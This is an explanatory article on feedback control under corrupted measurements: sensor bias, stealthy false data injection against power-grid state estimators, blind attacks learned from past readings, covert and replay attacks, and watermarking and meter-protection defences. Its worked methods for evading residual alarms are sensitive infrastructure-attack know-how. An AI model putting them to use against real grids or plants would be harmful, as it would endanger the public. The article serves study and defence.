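# Corrupted measurements in feedback loops, from attacked sensors to influenced human judgments

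## Feedback loops and their dependence on measurement

In a feedback loop, a device repeatedly measures a system, compares the measurement with a goal, and acts on the difference. Thermostats, cruise control, aircraft autopilots and the equipment that balances a power grid all work this way. Such a loop can be no more accurate than its measurements. For a long time, control engineers worried about random fluctuations in an instrument's readings and about the instrument wearing out. Once controllers began to receive readings over networks, someone could also alter the readings on purpose, and a branch of control theory grew up around that problem. The Stuxnet worm, aimed at Siemens industrial control systems, is a famous attack on control equipment. Developers also create a feedback loop when they train an AI system on people's ratings of its answers, with human judgment as the measurement.

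### The parts of a loop

In a heated house, the *plant*, or the thing under control, is the house, including its air and walls. A *sensor*, the thermometer, measures some aspect of the plant. An *estimator* uses the readings so far to work out the plant's condition. A cheap thermostat has hardly any estimator and uses the thermometer's reading directly, while an aircraft needs a good estimator. The *controller* compares the estimate with the thermostat setting and chooses an action, which the *actuator*, here the furnace, carries out. The house warms, the thermometer gives a new reading, and the cycle repeats.

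The *measurement channel* is everything between the plant's true condition and the number that reaches the controller. It can produce a misleading number even when every component works. The US Department of Energy advises mounting a thermostat on an interior wall, away from direct sunlight, drafts, doorways, skylights and windows, to prevent "ghost readings". A working thermostat in direct sunlight keeps its own patch of wall at 20 degrees while the rest of the room goes cold.

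Control theorists describe such loops with two equations. In the notation of Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, lightly simplified, they are:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

Here x(t) is the *state*, a list of n numbers that fully describes the plant at time t and usually cannot be observed directly. The controller's command is u(t). The matrix A describes how the state would change by itself in one time step, and B describes the effect of the command. The p sensors produce the readings y(t). Each row of C gives the weighted sum of the state's entries that one sensor measures, and e(t) is the difference between the readings and those sums. If a sensor is uncorrupted and noiseless, its entry in e(t) is zero.

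Real plants are not linear, as Tabuada and Shoukry (2019) acknowledge in *Secure state-estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*. They needed linearity to use the mathematical tools behind their first results, but the ideas have since carried over, at least conceptually, to nonlinear systems.

### When readings determine the state

Suppose two numbers describe the state of a house, its air temperature and its wall temperature, both in degrees above the outdoor temperature. With the furnace off, the air temperature an hour from now is 0.7 times the current air temperature plus 0.2 times the current wall temperature. The wall temperature an hour from now is 0.1 times the current air temperature plus 0.8 times the current wall temperature. The only thermometer measures the air temperature. Can its readings reveal the wall temperature?

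Two thermometer readings are enough to work out the wall temperature. If the thermometer shows 10 degrees and an hour later 9.4, the air's earlier temperature accounts for 0.7 × 10 = 7 degrees of the second reading, and the walls supplied the other 2.4. Since the walls contribute 0.2 of their temperature, they were at 2.4/0.2 = 12 degrees at the first reading. If the walls did not affect the air, the 0.2 would be zero, and no number of readings would show whether the walls were hot or cold.

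The same reasoning gives a general test. Without errors, and after subtracting the known effect of the commands, the reading at time t equals CAᵗx(0), so the test stacks C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ into one matrix. If this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent, the readings determine the starting state and therefore every later state, and the system is called *observable*. If the rank is less than n, some nonzero vector z satisfies Cz = CAz = CA²z = … = 0, and a plant that starts at x(0) gives exactly the same readings as one that starts at x(0) + z. Adding rows for higher powers of A would not raise the rank, because each of those powers is a linear combination of I, A, …, Aⁿ⁻¹ (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem). For the house, the rows are (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.2), which are independent, so the rank is 2.

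If no sensor is corrupted, observability guarantees that a system's state can be recovered, but the guarantee doesn't extend to corrupted sensors. In Tabuada and Shoukry's formulation, a system is observable exactly when an estimator can recover its state while correcting zero corrupted sensors. If the thermometer in the house always reads 1 degree high, it shows 11 and then 10.4, and the same arithmetic puts the walls at 13.5 degrees, which is 1.5 too warm. Some pair of temperatures can always match two readings, so two readings cannot reveal the error. A third reading allows a check. The estimated state predicts 9.66 for the next hour, and the thermometer shows 9.7. The gap between reading and prediction is the *residual*, which most alarms in control engineering rely on. Here, an error of a full degree leaves a residual of only 0.04 degrees.

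### A bad plant and a bad sensor

Without a thermometer, a householder who wants 20 degrees would have to calculate the furnace schedule in advance from the insulation, the weather and the furnace's exact output, and any error in those figures would affect the room's temperature. Feedback removes most of this burden, and a few lines of algebra show under what conditions.

Let x now stand for the room temperature alone, r for the target, and d for a disturbance that would move the temperature by d if nobody corrected it. The thermometer has a bias b, so it shows x + b. The controller responds to the gap between target and reading, and by the time its response has passed through the furnace and the house it has become a correction L times the size of the gap. L is the *loop gain*, the controller's gain multiplied by the plant's. Once things settle,

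x = d + L(r − x − b)

and collecting the terms in x gives

x = [L/(1+L)] r + [1/(1+L)] d − [L/(1+L)] b.

Engineers write S for 1/(1+L), the *sensitivity*, and T for L/(1+L), the *complementary sensitivity*. The two add up to 1 whatever the controller. Raising the loop gain therefore suppresses disturbances and admits sensor bias in the same motion:

| Loop gain L | What remains of a disturbance of 10 | Shift caused by a sensor bias of 10 |
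|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 999 | 0.01 | 9.99 |

At L = 99, feedback shrinks a disturbance of 10 to 0.1, but a thermometer that reads 10 too high leaves the room 9.9 too cold. The thermometer shows 0.1 above the setpoint in both cases, since −9.9 + 10 = 0.1 with the bias. *Feedback Fundamentals*, a lecture on control by Åström (2020), distinguishes the true variable from the measured one because a sensor error reaches the plant multiplied by T but reaches the reading multiplied only by S. The controller therefore makes the same correction of −9.9 in both cases, which offsets the disturbance but makes the room too cold when the thermometer is biased.

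Many controllers also add up the gap between the target and the reading over time, and keep adjusting until the gap is zero. Åström gives a short argument that if such a loop settles, it settles with this gap at exactly zero. The thermostat with a bias of 10 therefore ends up exactly 10 degrees off while its display shows the target temperature.

Feedback compensates for errors in the plant far better than for errors in measurement. With a loop gain L of 99 and a target of 20 degrees, the room settles at 19.8. If the furnace loses half its power unnoticed, the loop gain drops to 49.5 and the room settles at 19.6. Under a schedule fixed in advance, the same fault would have lowered the temperature by 10 degrees. If the furnace works properly but the thermometer shows half the true temperature, the room climbs to 39.2. For small changes, Åström states the rule as dT/T = S·dP/P, where P is the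 plant's gain. At L = 99, a 10 per cent error in the plant therefore becomes a 0.1 per cent error in the result. Åström lists "Make good systems from bad components" among the uses of feedback and gives the feedback amplifier as an example, but this applies to the components that act, not to those that measure.

Closing the loop replaces the need for an exact model of the plant with a need for trustworthy measurement, but only within limits. The loop can become unstable if the plant differs too much from the designer's model. Åström's condition for avoiding this is that the relative error in the plant stay below 1/|T|, where T is the complementary sensitivity function, and that the error term itself be stable. When T is near 1, this permits errors about as large as the plant's own gain. An estimator also needs a model, in the form of the matrices A, B and C, to turn readings into an estimate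 of the state. It continually corrects that estimate, but it can only use the readings to do so.

### Why ordinary noise does little harm

Feedback still works with real instruments, all of which are noisy, because the loop gain L depends on how fast a signal varies. Disturbances and targets mostly change slowly, whereas measurement noise mostly lies at high frequencies. The usual design, described in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, therefore makes L large for slow signals and small for fast ones. Where L is 0.01, T is also about 0.01, so a rapid fluctuation of 10 in the reading moves the plant by only about 0.1.

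At any single frequency, S + T = 1 still holds. S and T are complex numbers, so their sizes need not add up to 1, as Lanari notes in *Performance*. With a loop gain of size 1 that lags by a quarter of a cycle, both have size 0.71. But they can never both be small. T is also the factor by which the plant follows its target, so a sensor error has the same effect on the plant as an opposite change in the target. A thermostat set to 20 degrees that reads 3 degrees too high behaves exactly like an accurate one set to 17. Any loop that closely follows slow changes in its target will therefore follow a slow sensor error just as closely. Noise is harmless largely because it changes too fast for the loop to follow, but a person who tampers with a sensor can change the reading slowly.

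### Noise, faults and attacks

The loop equation includes the measurement error b but not its cause. The cause still matters because it determines what an engineer can assume about the error, and detection methods depend on such assumptions.

Noise is the mildest case. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes it in the standard way, as independent random errors that average zero, follow a bell curve and have a known spread. Under those assumptions, the Kalman filter, an estimator that weighs each new reading against the model's prediction, yields the smallest average squared error. The alarm threshold also depends on these assumptions. The usual test squares the residual, divides it by its normal variance and raises an alarm when the result exceeds the threshold. With one sensor, a normal spread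 of 0.1 degrees and a threshold of 9, the alarm sounds when the residual passes 0.3 degrees in either direction, which noise alone causes roughly once in 370 readings.

A *fault* is a breakdown, such as a probe corroding, drifting or sticking. Faults tend to distort the residual's bell curve, and the test detects them. It misses some that are too small or too slow, like the constant 1-degree error in the house with two temperatures, but nothing keeps a fault within the range that the test misses. The 2020 paper *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* attributes this to the fact that faults obey the laws of physics and belong to the physical properties of the system. It concludes that conventional fault diagnosis needs fundamental generalisation before it can deal with an intelligent adversary.

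An *attack* is an error that someone chooses, and they can choose it with the test in mind. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, define a stealthy attack as one that keeps the test's result at or below the threshold. They assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows the plant, the controller, the detector and the threshold, though they acknowledge that many real attackers know less. In the example above, such an attacker could hold the residual at 0.29 degrees, always in the same direction, without triggering the alarm. The error would not cancel out over a day, as noise of that size would. An attacker who knows enough about the model can evade the classical residuals altogether with carefully built attacks on sensors and actuators, according to earlier work described in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical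 control systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

Fawzi and colleagues review the older methods and find that each relies on an assumption that an attacker can violate. Robust control designs for the worst disturbance within an assumed limit, and stochastic estimation assumes a probability distribution. Fault detection generally builds one residual for each way the system can fail, which is practical when an engineer can list a handful of failures. If an attacker may control any 5 of 20 sensors, there are 15,504 cases to list.

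Attackers can also disguise an attack as an ordinary fault. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) notes that an adversary can imitate one fault or a coordinated series of them, and that a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong remedy. An operator might replace a working thermometer, for example, while the intruder keeps altering its messages. Xue and colleagues propose adding a second detector at the plant, which checks whether the arriving commands match what the controller would have computed from the plant's true output. A fault in the plant and an attack on the communication link then affect the two detectors differently. They prove this for linear systems and support it with simulations. The approach seems promising, but it assumes that the attacker cannot reach the detector at the plant.

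Fawzi and colleagues assume no limit on the size of the errors and no probability model for them. The attacker can corrupt either the sensor or its link. They treat the set of attacked sensors as fixed, reasoning that taking over another sensor is slow compared with the estimator's work. They also assume that at most q of the p sensors send altered readings, without assuming which ones.

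## False data that passes consistency checks

An attacker who controls several sensors can alter their readings so that they agree with one another. The standard example comes from power grids, which have many more meters than unknown quantities, so a wrong reading usually disagrees with the readings around it. Control centres have long used this disagreement to find broken meters, but the method fails when the altered readings agree. Engineers call this attack *false data injection*.

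### How a control centre estimates the state of a grid

A transmission grid is a network of *buses*, the junctions where lines, generators and customers meet. The power on a line depends mainly on the difference in *voltage angle* between its ends, which is how far the alternating voltage at one end runs ahead of the voltage at the other. In the simplified DC model, the flow equals this difference divided by the line's reactance, a fixed property of the line. Meters measure the line flows and the *injections*, the net power entering the grid at each bus. Only differences between angles matter, so engineers set the angle of one reference bus to zero. The other angles make up the state.

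Dán and Sandberg explain in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems* that the meters report too rarely to show fast changes. The estimator therefore treats the grid as steady and each batch of readings as a snapshot. This leaves only one of the feedback loop's two equations, the measurement equation, which power engineers write as z = Hx + e. Here z holds the m readings, x the n unknown angles and e the errors, and H corresponds to C in the thermostat example. *GenAI-FDIA* (2026), a study of machine-generated attacks, uses a standard 14-bus test grid with 54 meters and 13 unknown angles. Thirteen well-placed meters would be enough to determine the state, and the other 41 help to average out noise and expose faults.

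Because of noise, no set of angles matches all 54 readings exactly. The estimator picks the angles whose predicted readings come closest, meaning that they give the smallest sum of squared differences, with accurate meters counting for more. The solution is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W is a diagonal matrix that contains one over each meter's noise variance. The residual is z − Hx̂, and an alarm sounds if its length, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ.

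A grid with three buses is small enough to calculate by hand. The reference bus feeds two others, each over its own line with a reactance of 1. Let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts by which the angles at those two buses lag behind the reference. Meter 1 measures the flow on the first line, which is x₁, and meter 2 the flow on the second, which is x₂. Meter 3 measures the injection at the reference bus, which supplies both lines, so it should read x₁ + x₂. The rows of H are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the three meters are equally accurate, the formula for x̂ reduces to

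x̂₁ = (2z₁ − z₂ + z₃)/3 and x̂₂ = (2z₂ − z₁ + z₃)/3,

and the length of the residual is |z₁ + z₂ − z₃|/√3. With three meters and two unknowns, the alarm checks a single equation: whether the first two readings add up to the third. Suppose the true state is (3, 2) and, for simplicity, there is no noise.

| Readings | Estimated state | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 5), all honest | (3, 2) | 0 |
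| (4, 2, 5), meter 1 altered | (3.67, 1.67) | 0.58 |
| (4, 2, 6), meters 1 and 3 altered | (4, 2) | 0 |

If each meter's noise had a spread of 0.1, the residual would typically be about 0.1 long, so 0.58 would set off any reasonable alarm. The operator would know that something was wrong but not which meter was at fault, because an error of one unit in any of the three would explain the readings equally well. Altering two meters makes the estimate wrong by a full unit, yet the three readings fit together perfectly.

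### Why the residual does not change

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, prove that this works in any grid under the DC model. Suppose the attacker adds a vector a to the readings and chooses a = Hc for some vector c. The estimate becomes

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW times H is the identity matrix. The new residual is

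(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the old one. In the three-meter grid, c = (1, 0) gives a = (1, 0, 1), the change from (3, 2, 5) to (4, 2, 6).

The attacker can choose any c, and so can shift any estimated angle by any amount. The residual is exactly what it would have been without the false data, including the noise, so neither lowering the threshold nor running another test on the same residual would help the operator detect the attack. Only errors of the form Hc leave the residual unchanged, because any part of a that is not a combination of the columns of H changes it.

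An attack can also go undetected if a differs slightly from Hc, as long as the residual stays below the threshold τ. Liu and colleagues call this a *generalized* attack. In the three-meter grid with a threshold of 0.3, someone who controls only meter 1 could raise its reading by up to 0.52 without setting off the alarm. This would push the first estimate up by 0.35 and the second down by 0.17. Unlike an attack with a = Hc, a generalized attack can do only limited damage, and Liu and colleagues calculate the limit.

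Power engineers had known for decades that residual checks miss certain errors, as Dán and Sandberg point out. Liu and colleagues asked how someone could produce such errors on purpose, and how much access they would need.

### How many meters an attacker needs

An attacker cannot change the reading of a meter they can't reach, so Hc must be zero in that meter's row. If they control only meter 1 of the three, then c₂ = 0 and c₁ + c₂ = 0, so c = 0 and no attack exists. Controlling any two meters is enough. For instance, an attacker who controls meters 1 and 2 can report (4, 1, 5), which moves one unit of reported flow from the second line to the first and leaves the total unchanged.

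Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, an undetectable attack always exists if the attacker controls any m − n + 1 or more meters. At most n − 1 meters are then outside the attacker's control, and n − 1 equations cannot determine n unknowns, so some nonzero c leaves all of those meters' readings unchanged. Since H has full rank, Hc is not zero, and the whole change falls on meters that the attacker controls. In the three-meter grid, m − n + 1 is 2.

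This many meters are enough even in the worst possible selection, but a well-chosen selection can be far smaller. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard IEEE test grids with 9 to 300 buses. Meters measured the injection at every bus and the flows on every line, for a total of 1,122 meters in the largest grid.

| Attacker's aim in the 300-bus grid | Meters to alter |
|---|---|
| Some error somewhere, best meters chosen | 4 |
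| A chosen error in one angle, other estimates may change | at most 27 |
| A chosen error in one angle, all other estimates unchanged | typically about 10, always under 40 |
| Chosen errors in ten angles, all other estimates unchanged | 55 to 140 |
| Some error somewhere, meters picked at random | about 450 for near certainty |
| Some error somewhere, guaranteed for any selection | more than 820 |

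Four meters were enough in all five grids, and a regular PC found them in about a tenth of a second in the largest. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the many zeros in H. Most pairs of buses aren't directly connected, so each angle affects only a few meters. The angle of a bus connected to the rest of the grid by a single line affects only four, which measure the injection and the flow at each end of that line.

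A grid's size offers little protection. When the attacker held a random 30 per cent of the meters, an attack was possible about 60 per cent of the time in the 300-bus grid but only about 10 per cent of the time in the 118-bus grid. Dán and Sandberg calculated the smallest attack that would falsify each individual reading. In both the 14-bus and the 118-bus grid, altering six other readings was usually enough.

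### What stands in the attacker's way

In the 2009 version of their paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledged that an attacker needs both H and access to the meters, but warned that undetected errors might grow in later processing and have "catastrophic impacts". In the 2011 version, they were more cautious and concluded that such attacks "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids". They noted that H depends on which lines are in service and how they connect, which often change because of daily maintenance and unexpected outages. Normally only the control centre has the current configuration, and many of the meters sit in guarded substations. People also take part in the decisions, and an experienced operator may notice that something is odd.

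They also concede that the DC model is an approximation that becomes less accurate as grids grow. Reda, Anwar and Mahmood report in *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2021) that most industrial estimators use the full nonlinear equations for alternating current, the *AC model*. Several of the studies they review found that an AC estimator can detect even fairly small attacks built on the DC model, and that a successful attack on an AC estimator requires much more information about the grid. They consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the grid completely, because outsiders rarely know the current position of every switch and circuit breaker. But some attacks need only partial knowledge.

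### Learning the undetectable errors from past readings

An attacker who doesn't know H can use old, uncorrupted readings instead. Suppose records from the three-meter grid contain (3, 2, 5) and (4, 1, 5). Subtracting the first from the second gives (1, −1, 0), which is Hc for c = (1, −1), the same attack that works with meters 1 and 2. In any grid under the DC model, two uncorrupted readings differ by Hx − Hx′ = H(x − x′), apart from noise, so every such difference is an undetectable error. With enough records, the attacker can average out the noise. These attacks are called *blind* because the attacker never sees H.

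In *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) determine how much of H a blind attacker must recover when a grid's meters measure only line flows, under the DC model. Their answer relies on the fact that the angle differences around any closed loop of lines must add up to zero. Each difference is the line's flow times its reactance. Take a triangle of buses A, B and C, with reactances of 1 on AB, 1 on BC and 2 on AC. If 4 units flow from A to B and 2 from B to C, the angle difference from A to C is 6, so the flow on AC must be 3. An attacker who adds 2 to the reading on AB and leaves BC unchanged must add 1 to the reading on AC to keep the readings consistent.

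Li and colleagues prove that the residual test checks flow readings only against these loop conditions. The 118-bus grid has 186 lines and 69 independent loops, so an attacker who can alter all the flow readings has to satisfy 69 equations and can otherwise vary the readings freely. The attacker can find every undetectable attack if and only if they know the loops and the relative reactances within them. They don't need the absolute reactances, since doubling all three in the triangle leaves its loop condition unchanged, and they don't need to know about lines that belong to no loop. A single attack can require even less knowledge. To shift the angle at a bus with only one line, the attacker only has to change the four affected readings by the same amount, with the right signs.

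Li and colleagues then reconstructed the loop conditions from past flow readings alone. Their program selects a set of independent lines, works out which of them form a loop with each remaining line, and fits the coefficients. In the 118-bus grid, the recovered conditions overlapped with the true ones by more than 99 per cent until measurement noise reached about 6 per cent of a line's typical flow. At 10 per cent noise, the overlap was about 91 per cent, compared with 84 to 87 per cent for four older methods. For the AC model, their method also needs a map of the grid, and it is not yet known whether flow readings alone are enough.

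*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need the map. It relies on the general form of the AC equations, which is the same for every grid. Xiao and Weng built this form into an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, and trained it on 1,440 simulated past readings per grid. The attack shifts the compressed numbers and adds the resulting change in the network's output to the live readings. In six grids with 14 to 200 buses, the altered readings passed the standard alarm at least as often as it is designed to pass genuine ones. Removing the built-in equations made the attacks easier to detect. Xiao and Weng's proof assumes that the network reconstructs every reading perfectly, so the simulations are stronger evidence. *Cycle-Space Informed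 Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) presents a similar attack, using an autoencoder whose compressed layer is just large enough to hold the variables that determine a valid reading.

*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (late 2026) warns that studies overstate what an attack can do if they ignore the attacker's limited access to meters, because the altered readings must still agree with those the attacker cannot change. An attacker may know every error that would go undetected but control too few meters to produce any of them.

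Forged readings can also be detected because they contain too little noise. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, studied attackers who replace all the readings with the output of a neural network. A network trained to minimise squared error learns the predictable part of the readings and leaves out much of the random noise, so its forgeries agree with each other more closely than genuine readings do. In the 14-bus grid, the squared residual, weighted by the noise, was typically about 40 for genuine readings and between 2 and 10 for forged ones. The ordinary alarm sounds only when this number is too high, and it caught at most 5 per cent of the forgeries. An alarm that also sounds when the number is too low caught 89 to 99 per cent, with false alarms on about 4 per cent of genuine readings.

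The test takes few resources and is worth adding, but it relies on a flaw in one way of forging readings. The study does not consider attackers who adapt to it. An attacker who adds Hc to the live readings preserves their real noise, so the residual is neither too large nor too small.

### Which meters to protect

A meter that the attacker cannot alter restricts the choice of c. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, show that to rule out these attacks it is necessary and sufficient to protect a *basic* set of meters, meaning n meters whose readings alone determine the state. If the protected meters make the grid observable, only c = 0 leaves all their readings unchanged. Otherwise some nonzero c does too, and the attacker can use it.

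In the three-meter grid, any two meters form a basic set. If the operator protects meters 1 and 2, the attacker can change only meter 3, and the residual reveals the change. Protecting only meter 3 would still allow the false readings (4, 1, 5). The choice of meters matters as well as the number. Two meters at opposite ends of the same line measure the same quantity under the DC model, so protecting both is no better than protecting one.

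For the 14-bus grid, this means protecting 13 of the 54 meters. Dán and Sandberg considered a cheaper arrangement, which protects all the meters at a substation by securing the shared unit that usually sends their readings. Four units were then enough for the 14-bus grid and 34 for the 118-bus grid. Every substation must either have a protected unit or be next to one that does, since otherwise an attacker can shift its angle by altering readings there and at its neighbours. This condition is not sufficient. Protecting substations 2, 8, 10 and 13 of the 14-bus grid satisfies it, but an attacker can still falsify the angle at bus 4 by changing eight readings at three substations. Protecting substations 2, 6, 7 and 9 instead is sufficient.

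In the 118-bus grid, attacks through the substations' units took little effort until protection was almost complete. Bi and Zhang (2016), in *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid*, suggest starting with the most important angles and protecting a set of meters that determines them. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general. For four chosen buses in a 57-bus grid, trying every combination would take about 90 years on an ordinary computer. Reformulating the search as a network flow problem cut this to 3.7 seconds, and an approximate method took 0.12 seconds.

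The operator also has to decide how to protect the meters. Bi and Zhang mention guards, video monitoring and tamper-proof communication, while Dán and Sandberg consider encrypting devices. Encryption secures the link but doesn't stop someone from tampering with the meter before it sends its reading. The operator can also change the grid itself from time to time so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. Li and colleagues' result shows that, under the DC model, this works only if the change alters the loop conditions. Changing the reactance of a line that belongs to no loop leaves the attacker's knowledge as good as before. So does scaling all the reactances in a loop by the same factor, provided that the loop shares no line with another. If loops do share lines, the attacker's knowledge stays good only if all of them are scaled by the same factor, because scaling just one would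 change the relative reactances in its neighbours.

### What agreement between meters can establish

Xiao and Weng describe the limit geometrically. The accurate readings for all of a grid's possible states form a surface within the space of all conceivable readings. For the three-meter grid, the surface is the plane z₃ = z₁ + z₂. The residual measures the distance from the actual readings to this surface, so it is zero for accurate readings and for false ones that describe another possible state. A detector that learns the surface from data has the same weakness, and the one Xiao and Weng tested missed even more of the altered readings than the standard alarm did.

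More sophisticated processing of the same readings cannot remove this limit. If the true state were (4, 2), accurate meters would send (4, 2, 6). An alarm that rejected those numbers when an attacker sent them would also reject them when they were true. Redundant meters can therefore expose false readings only when the readings are inconsistent, and adding more meters helps only if the attacker cannot alter them to match.

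To tell the two cases apart, an operator needs other information, such as a reading from a protected meter or prior knowledge of which states are likely. Liu, Ning and Reiter mention a detection method, proposed by other researchers, that is based on such prior knowledge. If demand has never been high enough to produce the state (4, 2), the readings (4, 2, 6) are suspicious even though they are consistent with one another. This works only against improbable states, and an attacker who knows the usual pattern of demand can choose a false state that fits it.

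## Replayed and spoofed signals over time

A power-grid estimator treats each batch of readings as a snapshot. In a plant that changes over time, the readings at one moment also limit what the next readings can be, giving the operator another check. In the house with two temperatures, a thermometer that always read 1 degree high fitted the first two readings, but the third left a small residual. An attacker can avoid this by choosing errors consistent with how the plant changes over time. They can also replay the plant's earlier readings, or *spoof* a sensor, which means feeding it a counterfeit physical signal so that a working instrument reports the wrong value.

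### Undetectable attacks on a changing plant

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define when an attack on such a plant is undetectable. Let y(x₀, a, t) stand for the readings at time t from a plant that started in state x₀ and is under the attack a. The attack is undetectable if there are two starting states x₁ and x₂ for which

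y(x₁, a, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t.

The left side is what the operator receives during the attack, and the right side is what an unattacked plant would have sent from a different initial state. No alarm that relies on the readings can therefore distinguish the two cases.

Suppose the air in the house is at 10 degrees and the walls at 12, so that an accurate thermometer shows 10, 9.4 and 8.7 over three hours. An intruder adds 1 to the first reading, 0.9 to the second and 0.81 to the third, which gives 11, 10.3 and 9.51. A house that started with the air at 11 and the walls at 13 would produce the same readings, so the residual stays at zero for as long as the intruder continues the pattern. The attack works because a house that is 1 degree warmer throughout loses a tenth of the remaining difference every hour. These errors are the counterpart over time of the errors a = Hc in the power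 grid.

Pasqualetti and colleagues also give a test for whether such an attack exists. In discrete time, it asks for a number s, a nonzero vector x and a vector g that satisfy

(sI − A)x = Bₐg and Cx + Dₐg = 0,

where Bₐ and Dₐ mark the parts of the plant and the sensors that the attacker can influence. The vector x is the gap between the true state and the pretended one. It grows or shrinks by the factor s at each step, while the attacker's changes g cancel its effect on every reading. In the house, s is 0.9, x is (−1, −1) and g is 1. With a second, honest thermometer on the wall, the intruder could no longer do this by altering the air reading alone. The pretended wall temperature would have to match the true one at all times, but warmer air would warm the walls within the hour.

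The size of s determines how much harm an attacker can do by corrupting only the sensors. The intruder's false one-degree offset shrinks to 0.08 degrees after a day. In an unstable plant, such as a rocket balancing on its thrust, s can be larger than 1. An error that starts at 0.01 units and grows by 10 per cent per step exceeds one unit after 49 steps, without producing any residual.

An attacker who can also manipulate the actuators can do lasting harm to a stable plant. They could run the furnace harder and subtract the extra warmth from the thermometer's readings. This is a *covert attack*, and Anand and colleagues note that it is provably undetectable if the attacker knows the plant, the controller and the detector. Pasqualetti and colleagues modeled an example in a municipal water network, where the attacker steals water from a reservoir and falsifies the measurements to hide the loss.

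An attack that is undetectable in a noise-free plant remains undetectable when noise is present. However, Pasqualetti and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the exact model and the full state at all times, and few real intruders know that much.

### Playing back old readings

To carry out a *replay attack*, an attacker needs no model of the plant and only has to know that the operator expects it to be in a steady state. The attacker records the sensor readings while the plant runs normally, then sends the recording to the control room while driving the plant to a different state. Sinopoli's seminar summary, *Secure Control Against replay Attacks*, compares this to intruders playing back old security video while they work.

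A water tank shows why the recording passes the residual test. Let x be the water's height above its target, in centimetres. Only the pump and random disturbances change the level. A pump command u changes it by u centimetres, and the disturbances have a variance of 0.5. The sensor's noise has a variance of 1. The operator wants to minimize the average of 0.5x² + u², so that neither the level nor the pump moves much. The best estimator moves its estimate halfway from the predicted level to the reading, and the best controller then uses the pump to remove half of the estimated deviation. The next prediction is therefore a quarter of the old prediction plus a quarter of the reading.

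Suppose an attacker plays back last week's readings, and today's first prediction differs from last week's by 2 centimetres. The same readings correct both weeks' predictions, so the difference falls to 0.5 centimetres, then 0.125, then 0.03. Within a few steps the residuals are almost identical to last week's, so they look normal. Meanwhile the pump responds to last week's water level. If the attacker opens a drain that removes 1 centimetre per step, the tank is about a metre low after 100 steps, but the display still shows ordinary small fluctuations around the target.

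In a plant with several state variables, the quarter becomes the matrix M = (A + BF)(I − KC), where K is the estimator's gain and F the controller's. Liu, Mo and Johansson explain in their survey, *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, that the outcome depends on whether M is stable, meaning that repeated multiplication by it shrinks every vector toward zero. If M is stable, the alarm ends up sounding no more often during the attack than in normal operation. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) calls the detector "completely useless" in this case. If M is unstable, the difference between the predictions grows, and the alarm eventually sounds. This cannot happen in the tank, because M is always stable for a plant with one state variable and the standard estimator and controller.

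### Adding a secret signal

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence against replayed readings in 2009. The controller adds a small random signal, called a *physical watermark*, to each command and stores it. Live readings reflect that signal, but a recording reflects only an earlier one. Similarly, a guard who suspects that a security video is a recording could ask a colleague in the room to hold up three fingers.

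The alarm adds up the usual squared and scaled residuals over the last T readings. With m sensors, the total averages mT on a normal day. During a replay, according to Liu, Mo and Johansson, the average rises to

mT + 2T · tr(CᵀP⁻¹CU),

where P is the normal covariance of the residuals, "tr" is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and U measures how much of the random signal builds up in the predictions. U solves U = MUMᵀ + BQBᵀ, with Q the covariance of the watermark. The factor 2 appears because the signal in the recording and today's signal both add to the mismatch.

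The watermark worsens control during normal operation because it adds pump movements that the tank level doesn't require. Without a watermark, the operator's average cost for the tank is 0.75. A watermark with variance q adds 2q, half from the extra pumping and half from the deviations that follow. During a replay, the statistic per reading averages 1 + 16q/15. The last column of the table shows how many readings the alarm must sum over for the average total under attack to be three standard deviations above the normal average.

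| Variance of the watermark | Operator's cost | Statistic per reading during a replay | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | no number is enough |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.11 | about 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.53 | about 63 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 2.07 | about 16 |

Halving the watermark's variance halves the extra cost but quadruples the number of readings needed for a reliable alarm. With the weakest watermark in the table, which raises the cost by 27 per cent, a drain of 1 centimetre per step would remove 16 metres of water before the alarm became reliable. With the strongest, it would remove only about 16 centimetres, but the cost would be nearly four times the original.

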